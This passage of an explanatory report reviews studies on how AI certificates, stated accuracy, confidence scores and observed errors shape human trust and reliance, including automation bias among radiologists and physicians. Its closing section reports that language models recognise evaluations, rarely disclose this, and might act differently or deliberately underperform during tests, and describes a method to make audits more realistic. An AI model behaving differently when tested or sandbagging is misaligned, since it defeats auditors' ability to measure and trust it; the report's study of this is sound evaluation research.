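That conclusion also requires relative self-reliance, the rate at which people keep a right answer when the system is wrong, which the summary does not report. Without it, the result has two possible explanations. People who have seen a system fail may start to dismiss its good advice along with the bad, and a certificate may counter this. Or the certificate may make people more likely to accept any advice, including wrong answers.

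An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that people judge 100 cases with two possible answers and are right on 70 of them by themselves. Their errors are independent of the system's, and they keep their answer whenever the system agrees. A certificate raises relative AI reliance by 15 percentage points:

| | System right in 60% of cases | System right in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
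| Person first wrong, system right | 18 cases | 27 cases |
| Person first right, system wrong | 28 cases | 7 cases |
| Right answers gained through the certificate | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Fall in relative self-reliance that cancels the gain | 10 points | 58 points |

If people using the unreliable system without a certificate have a relative AI reliance of 50% and a relative self-reliance of 70%, they are right in 70.6 cases. If the certificate raises relative AI reliance to 65% and leaves relative self-reliance unchanged, they are right in 73.3. If it also lowers relative self-reliance to 55%, they are right in 69.1, fewer than they would get right without the system.

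A tendency to give in therefore does the most harm when the system is unreliable, which is where the experiment found the increase. When a system is right 90% of the time, people rarely give up a right answer by agreeing with it, and almost any extra agreement helps them. Researchers need to report both rates, or at least how many final answers were right, before they call the effect of a certificate on an unreliable system beneficial.

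The result again separates trust from reliance, since the certificate had no direct effect on trust after use but did affect how often people took good advice. Timing may be one reason. People made their decisions while working through the cases, when the certificate may still have influenced them, and answered the final questionnaire after seeing all the cases.

### Labels on systems that people only read about

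Labels appear to have larger effects in studies that ask people how they would feel about a described system. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan application) and one low-stakes scenario (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in the AI in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same two systems again as if the systems had the label.

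With the label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. People still trusted a labelled AI that makes a diagnosis or decides on a loan less than they trusted an unlabelled one that recommends music or plans a route.

These increases may overstate the label's effect. Participants knew that only the label had changed between the two ratings, and could guess which answer the researchers expected. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, so the survey cannot show how much ratings rise for that reason alone.

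The label also gives no accuracy figure. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and "reliability" includes things like keeping the service running without interruption. A diagnostic system that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time could both carry the label, and a nine-point increase in trust cannot be appropriate for both.

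De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing a certification label to only some participants. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that uses a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the label rated the system's competence about 0.95 points higher than those who did not. Their intention to use such a system was 1.1 points higher.

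In the second study, with 232 people, the same label raised perceived competence by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first. The study also tested a longer label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. This label raised perceived competence by 2.63 points, although it included no results for any of the requirements. Participants therefore trusted the system more without learning anything about how well it chose candidates.

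Both studies recruited through social media, and most participants had a university degree. For the third study, de Almeida and colleagues recruited 846 people through an online panel to match the British population. The longer label raised perceived competence by only about 0.8 points, from 4.27 to 5.06. Unlike in the first two studies, the researchers told all participants that certification labels exist and whether the system had one, so the sample may not be the only reason for the smaller effect. The effect had the same direction in all three studies, but a company could not use them to predict how much a label would change its own customers' views.

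In the third study, half the participants judged low-stakes systems, which recommend songs or television series, and half judged high-stakes systems, which decide on job and university applications. The label worked about equally well for both. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger effects for high-stakes systems. Their participants already trusted the low-stakes systems more before seeing the label, which left less room for an increase.

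### What a missing label suggests

Certification can also affect uncertified products. Each participant in the third study rated two systems. Those who saw a label on one system rated the competence of the other, unlabelled system at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no labels. They also reported a lower intention to use the unlabelled system, at 3.03 compared with 3.32.

The drop is small, but it affects good products as well as bad ones. A bleed detector may lack a label because its maker is small or the certifying body has a waiting list. If staff take the missing label as a bad sign, they will rely too little on a product that works well. The effect may be weaker outside the experiment, because de Almeida and colleagues stated that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate, and few companies advertise that.

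People seem to assume that an unlabelled product is average when nobody points out that the label is missing. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people from Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had none. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level on the label, and people rated unlabelled products much like those with a yellow label.

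Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a higher level. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. People who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting products with a green light more and those with a red light less.

A label with several levels has an advantage over a plain seal because a buyer can tell a product that did badly from one that nobody has assessed, but the label still has to be accurate. Pfeuffer's study shows that people understand a traffic light label and adjust their trust to it. However, Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and did not tell participants what a product had to achieve for each, and the experiment included no product performance to compare the colours with. Whether people's trust would match a real product's performance depends on how well an assessor's colours track that performance.

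### Seals that changed little

By contrast, an earlier online study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), tested several kinds of seal for AI systems and found that they generally did not affect trust. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. However, participants already had opinions of the institution before the study, so those who trusted it may also differ in other ways that make them receptive to a seal.

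A stronger kind of assurance did not help either. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the cases in the sample. For a robo-adviser, a program that invests clients' money, a proof could establish that a client who wants to avoid risk always gets a low-risk portfolio:

for every client x: if x is risk-averse, the portfolio f(x) is low-risk

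If the property doesn't hold, the checking program produces a client profile that violates it. The proof covers only the property written in the formula, so a verified adviser can still pick low-risk investments that do badly.

In an online study, Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Three groups dealt with a robo-adviser, which had no assurance for the first group, a certificate from TÜV for the second, and a formal proof for the third. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

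| Adviser | Trust before the outcome (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI with a formal proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither trust nor the sum invested differed measurably between the three AI groups, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on investment. Participants invested on average about €2,800 more with the certified adviser than with the one without assurance. Individual sums varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly €4,900 less to €10,400 more. The median investment was €65,000 with a formal proof and €50,000 in the other two AI groups, but a test that compares ranks instead of averages found no reliable difference either.

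The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better. This is surprising because hardly anyone outside computer science could follow such a proof. Participants in the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues understood verification seals less well than any other kind, yet wanted them the most. People may value a proof because it sounds final, which becomes a problem if they think it guarantees more than the formula covers.

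The scenario then jumped ahead five years. Half the participants read that the adviser had gained 10% a year, and half that it had lost 3%. These returns affected their trust much more than the certificate or the proof had. Tausch and colleagues had predicted that failure would reduce trust in a certified or verified adviser more than in one without assurance, as later happened in the bacteria experiment. They report that assurance had almost no effect on any outcome except felt understanding.

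One investment result is weak evidence of how good an adviser is. In the scenario, market conditions were part of the reason for both the gain and the loss, and a good adviser can lose money in a bad market. People who let a single outcome override an external assessment may be replacing one unreliable measure with another. Participants in the bacteria experiment had a better reason to change their minds, because they had worked with the system themselves.

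### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what participants judged, and in how the researchers measured the effect:

| Study | What participants judged | Measure | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, 302 people | Two systems they read about, first without and then with a label | Trust, 0 to 100 | +9.1 (high stakes), +6.6 (low stakes) |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third study, 846 people | An invented system, with a label or expressly without one | Perceived competence, 1 to 7 | +0.8 |
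| Pfeuffer, 100 people | Pictures of invented products | Trust, 1 to 5 | Rose with the level shown |
| Wischnewski and colleagues, online study | AI systems with different seals | Trust | None in general; positive with a trusted issuer |
| Tausch and colleagues, 520 people | An adviser for imaginary money | Trust, 1 to 5, and sum invested | None detected |
| OwnYourAI on the bacteria experiment, 644 people | A system they then used | Trust before and after use; relative AI reliance | +0.34 before use, no direct effect after; more correct advice followed from unreliable systems |

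In 2024, Wischnewski and colleagues explained their lack of an effect with a "trust tipping point", an idea from earlier work by Adam and colleagues that a label helps a system people distrust but adds nothing once trust has passed a certain level. The Swiss survey partly fits this idea, as the label had a larger effect in the scenarios that people trusted less.

Average trust without a certificate was 3.16 in the robo-adviser experiment and 3.19 in the bacteria experiment. If both used the same scale, people started with almost the same level of trust, so starting trust does not explain why the certificate raised trust by 0.34 points in one experiment but not in the other.

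The wording around the certificate may matter more. Participants in the robo-adviser study read that TÜV had tested the system, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. The first text gives readers little reason to expect better results from the certified adviser, while the second suggests that a certified system will perform better. If the disclaimer removed the effect, that was appropriate, because a certificate for standards and processes should not by itself convince anyone that an investment will succeed. Testing whether the disclaimer removed the effect would require another group that sees the same TÜV certificate without it.

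A well-known issuer is evidently not enough to make a certification label effective. Germans know TÜV from car inspections, but its certificate made no measurable difference for the robo-adviser. TÜV's reputation for inspecting cars may not carry over to software that picks investments. The 2024 result concerns people who trust the issuer, which is a stricter condition than having heard of it.

Most of these studies also measure what people say rather than what they do. Intention to use a job-screening system is especially far from actual behavior, since applicants rarely get to choose whether an employer uses one. The amount people invested through robo-advisers is closer to a real decision, but nobody in that study could lose any money. Trust explained about 24% of the variation in that amount, so most of it depended on other things, such as people's attitude to risk.

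A label can lower people's trust in an AI system and still have only a limited effect on how far its advice sways them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this in an experiment that used warnings rather than certificates. It tested a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. The 2,610 participants saw no label, a plain notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of sycophancy. The plain notice had no measurable effect. Both warnings lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which put the average person who saw one at about the 46th percentile of people who saw no warning. They also made people less likely to say that they would use the system again.

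The study is a reason for caution about any label that has only been shown to change questionnaire answers, though its findings about a warning on an AI that flatters users might not apply to a certificate on a bleed detector. To find out whether a label changes how its radiologists read scans, a hospital has to compare their first and final readings with and without the label.

### What people think a certificate covers

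The effect of a label also depends on what readers believe somebody has checked, and an accurate label can still mislead most of them about what one of its criteria means. Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had heard of AI but did not work with it, and asked whether the label's four criteria meant what they had assumed. Eleven said the definition of security covered what they had in mind. Nine said the same for data protection and 8 for reliability, but only 2 did for "fair user interaction".

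The interviewees welcomed the label mainly because it addressed their worries about data. Several wanted information on performance, which the label lacked. One suggested adding how often the AI had been right, and saw a difference between 99% and 80%. Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with a label to one without, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

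The interviewees also expected confusion if every industry body issued its own label. One compared this with organic food, where she counted about 20 labels and could no longer tell them apart. AI vendors can already choose among several BSI and TÜV schemes that examine quite different things.

In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some participants worried that putting technical performance measures on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. One distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label's claim about a model's performance. Participants also disagreed about who should issue labels. One wanted a central body, so that companies could not invent their own, while another thought open access to the certification method would let people check for themselves whether a system works as they imagine.

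OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups wanted independent certifiers, but the lay users viewed certification more positively. The lay users may overestimate what certifiers check, or the experts may underestimate how useful a simple signal is to people who cannot check anything themselves, but 30 interviews are too few to tell which.

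Lay users preferred that certifiers recheck a system every year, while experts preferred a recheck whenever the developer updates it. The experts' rule would keep the certificate tied to the version in use but would not prompt a new check when a hospital's patients or scanners change.

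## How people respond to stated accuracy and to visible errors

A certification label usually carries no accuracy figure, but many suppliers state one, and people who use a system see some of its mistakes. *Understanding the effect of accuracy on trust in machine learning models* (Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, 2019) reports experiments that distinguished a model's stated accuracy, the figure people read beforehand, from its observed accuracy, the share of right answers they then saw. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the accuracy people observed. Later comparisons of stated and observed accuracy build on these experiments.

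To observe accuracy, a user has to find out which answers were right, which is not always possible.

### Judging an AI without knowing the answers

Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people who get no feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This works only for people who are usually right. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and they err independently on yes-or-no questions, the probability that they agree is

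h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

A radiologist who is right 93% of the time would agree on about 90% of scans with a system that is right 96.2% of the time, and on about 85% with one that is right 90.8% of the time. Over a few hundred scans, the radiologist could notice the difference. Someone who is right half the time will agree with any system half the time, so they learn nothing about its accuracy from how often they agree with it.

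Agreement also misleads when the person and the AI make the same mistakes. In the Stockholm comparison, the two weaker products caught at most 6 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. When a product missed the same bleed, its result would have seemed to confirm the radiologist's own reading.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, independently varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy. However, the advisers' accuracy did affect how much participants' confidence shifted after advice. Agreement still had an effect when participants got feedback.

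People also treat agreement between the parts of an AI system's advice as a sign that the advice is right, even though parts produced by the same model can share its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants relied more on the AI when the parts of its advice agreed, although agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested the effect of feedback. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure what the students had learned from the model's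 record.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average. The model argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who let it talk them out of the right one:

| | Model right in the first four | Model wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
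| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record had no clear effect, since the 10-point gap could be due to chance. With feedback, students were much better at resisting a model that had always been wrong than one that had always been right.

The feedback was accurate for everyone, but two-thirds of the students who saw that their model had a good record gave up a right answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same model and no feedback. Four right answers are little evidence of a system's accuracy, since a system that is right 80% of the time will get four in a row about 41% of the time. A radiologist who has just seen a detector catch a few difficult bleeds has about as little evidence.

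Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the model from their first conversations and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. In an experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on a final question they were unsure about, the two models persuaded them about equally often (89% and 90% of cases).

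Conversation made the advice more persuasive. In the third experiment, a single message stating the wrong answer persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. A bleed detector that only raises a flag is closer to the single message, and a chatbot that explains its diagnosis is closer to the conversation, although most chatbots are not instructed to argue for a wrong answer.

### A market of good and bad systems

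Feedback on one system is of limited use to someone choosing among many. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied this choice using the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones (the lemons) before buying.

The 330 online participants each made 30 yes-or-no decisions. Ten were about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, without seeing its answer first. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones were right 15% of the time. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about £0.10, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

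After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right. Then a new set of ten systems appeared, so nobody could stay with one that had worked. The share of bad systems stayed the same, at three, six or nine out of ten depending on the group. Participants knew the share was constant but didn't know how large it was.

The groups also differed in what they could see:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
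- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. It was about 90% for every good system, but also for a third of the bad ones. The other bad systems scored about 65%.
- With full disclosure, they saw the accuracy score and a data-quality score, which together identified the good systems with certainty.

The first two conditions each had 50 participants for each share of bad systems. The full disclosure condition had 30, all in the market with nine bad systems.

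The accuracy score corresponds to certified performance. A bad system with a high score has a performance gap of about 75 percentage points, and the data-quality score shows whether such a gap exists. From the design one can work out how often a delegated decision will be right:

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking at random | Picking among high accuracy scores | Picking with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
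| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | Not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90.0% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people answering alone would be right about 55% of the time. Such a person would earn 16.5 coins on average by answering alone, 27 by delegating to a good system and 4.5 by delegating to a bad one. The best policy is therefore always to delegate when three systems are bad, to delegate when six are bad only if the accuracy score is visible, and to delegate when nine are bad only if both scores are visible.

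Participants delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They under-relied where bad systems were rare and over-relied where they were common. A few of the delegations in the worst market may have been sensible trials, because a participant who never delegates learns nothing about the systems, but one decision in three over 30 rounds seems too often for trials to be the main explanation.

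Participants' wrong beliefs about how common bad systems were explain part of this. They overestimated the share of bad systems in the best market and underestimated it in the other two, and their estimates hardly improved with experience.

The accuracy score changed which systems people chose but did not measurably change how often they delegated. Compared with participants who saw only names, those who saw the score got about 1.2 more answers right per ten decisions when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, including three of the four with high scores, the gain was 0.3, which could be chance. The score, though incomplete, therefore helped as long as most of the high-scoring systems were good.

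With full disclosure, participants almost never picked a bad system, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They answered the rest themselves, although they could have used a system they knew to be right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and remaining distrust as reasons, but they did not test these explanations in the experiment.

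Real markets probably contain few products this bad. A system that answers only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly does far worse than a coin toss, so avoiding it helps more than avoiding an ordinary weak product. Participants also had to delegate blind, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan and the software's output before deciding.

### Misleading confidence scores

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, the answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Users can then rely more on answers with higher scores.

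Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People without help were right about 65% of the time. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants judged 30 more, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's answer.

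| AI's average stated confidence | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, participants lost about two-fifths of the benefit or more, probably because they compared its confidence with their own. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer will reasonably switch if the AI shows 80%, but will be worse off if its true chance of being right is 70%. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was appropriate.

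An AI's confidence can also look reasonable on average but be wrong in individual cases. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The simulated AI answered ten correctly. Its confidence matched its accuracy on eight puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

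Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the stated confidence matched the accuracy of the advice, and by 2 points where it was reversed. With reversed confidence, an odds-based measure of accepting wrong advice was about three times as high, and a similar measure of rejecting right advice was nearly twelve times as high. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so participants who rejected a right answer were unlikely to find it on their own.

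An audit that counts only errors would give all three AI systems in the city experiment the same figure, 70%, although one was worth almost twice as much to its users as another. A hospital whose software displays confidence scores therefore has to check those scores too, for instance by counting how many alerts marked 90% turn out to be right.

### When the errors come

Two people can see an AI make the same number of errors and form different opinions of it. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images, each with an AI's verdict. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came on the first image, on the last image or at a random position.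 Other people had rated the false alarms beforehand as severe or mild.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trust afterwards averaged 3.03 with severe errors and 3.27 with mild ones. Timing alone made little difference, with averages of 3.11 for an error at the start and 3.01 for one at the end. The combination of severity and timing mattered more. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one there. In detailed comparisons, the effect of a late, severe error was clear only for the military role.

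Users are right to consider severity, because they should rely less on a system whose mistakes do more damage. But as long as the system stays the same, the order of its errors is a poor reason to trust it more or less. One error in 14 images is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%, whichever image it falls on. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging a demonstration to end well. They measured only ratings, so their study doesn't show whether participants would also have followed the AI less.

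The order of errors is informative when a system gets worse. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested whether people notice such a decline. Its 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or distinguished photographs from AI-generated images, first without help and later with simulated AI advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, and returned to 90% for the last three.

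The study measured performance by d′, a score for how well a person tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The score fell from 2.0 before the decline to about 1.35 during it. For someone who favours neither category, that is a drop from about 84% correct answers to 75%. People therefore followed a good deal of the bad advice.

Participants' trust did not change noticeably when the accuracy of the advice fell to 75%. It was lower only when they rated it again after the block at 45% accuracy. (The abstract has this the other way round, but in the results section trust fell and distrust rose.) Trust stayed low after the accuracy of the advice recovered, but performance returned to its earlier level, so participants apparently kept using advice that they said they trusted less.

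The decline these participants missed was larger than the one staff missed in the earlier Danish hospital example, and it happened within about an hour of continuous use rather than over months.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Most of these participants had no training in the task. Professionals can check the AI's answer against their own judgement, but they also show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. The problem predates current AI. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

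The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
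|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's suggestion was wrong. But they had good reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. It was correct on only 70% of the last 40 mammograms, and a system with that accuracy would get the first ten all right only about 3% of the time. The first ten therefore misrepresented its accuracy on the rest, much as a test on easy cases misrepresents a system's accuracy on a hospital's caseload.

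The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured unaided performance. Right advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The article adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

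The harm this does depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the very experienced radiologists had received wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, as in the last 40 mammograms, they would have rated 71.3% of mammograms correctly, 11 points fewer than with suggestions that were always right. With wrong suggestions in 2.3% of cases, they would have lost less than one point. The inexperienced radiologists would have lost 18 points at the 30% error rate and 1.4 points at the 2.3% rate.

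*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it, and in 32, a pathologist who had been right without it was wrong with it. Only 12 of those 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Pathologists who refused this product's advice for fear of automation bias would have lost far more correct diagnoses than they gained.

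Language models also help doctors on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's in 64.3% of cases.

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether a citation supported the model's advice. With a supporting citation, relative AI reliance was 77%, against 34% without one, but relative self-reliance was 35%, against 92%. The physicians treated supported answers as correct, and gave up their own right answers for the model's wrong ones about two-thirds of the time. If the citations caused the whole difference, they would have improved accuracy only if cases where the physician was wrong and the model right were at least a third more common than the reverse. Answers with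 good citations may also have been more convincing for other reasons.

### Mistakes that better information did and did not correct

Several of these experiments added information and measured the result, so they can separate wrong beliefs about a system from poor use of correct ones. In Erlei and colleagues' worst market, participants who saw only names got about 4.3 answers right per ten decisions, and those who saw both scores got about 7.4. Always delegating to a good system would have produced 9, so the information closed about two-thirds of the gap. Participants who saw both scores already knew everything they needed, so a more accurate certificate could not have closed the remaining third.

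Information helped less when Li, Yang and colleagues repeated the city experiment with another 126 people. They told participants before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also received feedback on every practice photograph and learned the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters recognised the miscalibration, up from just over a quarter, but their results did not improve. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, compared with 12.5 with the calibrated one.

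When people were told that the AI was overconfident, they accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before. People needed a way to correct the AI's confidence scores, such as subtracting ten points from each, but they learned only that something was wrong with the AI. Li and colleagues did not test a numerical correction.

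General warnings have the same weakness. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, half of the participants first read a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice. The warning did not improve their performance. It slightly reduced how much they benefited from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. The study cites another experiment in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

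Explanations have not reliably helped professionals reject bad advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased answer from a language model, and seeing the model's reasoning did not prevent this. The physicians tended to rate these biased answers as neutral or poor, so some may have sensed a problem without finding the right diagnosis. That study's estimates are very imprecise.

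In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues found that physicians trained in AI literacy still made worse diagnoses when a language model's recommendations contained errors. All the physicians had this training, so the trial could not measure how much the training helped.

The most effective information identified which system or answer to rely on. The accuracy score steered participants towards better systems, well-calibrated confidence showed which answers were worth accepting, and feedback revealed that one model was always wrong. A general warning, or a statement that an AI is overconfident, applies to every answer, so people who act on it will reject good advice along with bad. For example, a warning that a bleed detector "may miss bleeds" applies to every scan, but a radiologist who learns that it "misses a quarter of small bleeds" knows to look again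 for small ones.

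## Designing audits and certificates that track performance in use

A certificate can warn radiologists that a detector misses a quarter of small bleeds only if an auditor has measured that rate on the version they use and on patients like theirs. The rate must then stay accurate while the certificate is valid. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the ways this can fail, but they require more cases, access or staff time, and few have been tested on a product in use.

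### Systems that recognise a test

Test recognition is a system's ability to detect that it is being tested, which allows it to behave differently during the test. Even simple software can do this. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that reduced emissions under laboratory conditions. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, but language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. A bleed detector that only reads images is unlikely to recognise a test, but a hospital assistant built on a language model might.

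In 96% of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the test and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure appears in a Chinese news report on those findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers the possibility may still decide that the situation is real, or behave the same either way.

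Auditors cannot rely on a model to disclose when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

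For a certificate, how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test matters more than how often it recognises one. Anthropic examined its audits of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, and linked test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. Without the direction and size of the change, a reader cannot correct the audit's result. A model that recognises a test could look safer than it is, or it might deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

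One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called critique refinement. It uses Petri, a tool in which one AI model audits another by simulating the user and the environment. The auditing model drafts four versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditing model rewrites it twice, and the copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use.

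To measure how realistic the audits were, researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit transcript and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time.

| Model under audit | Audit judged more realistic, ordinary method | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
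| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

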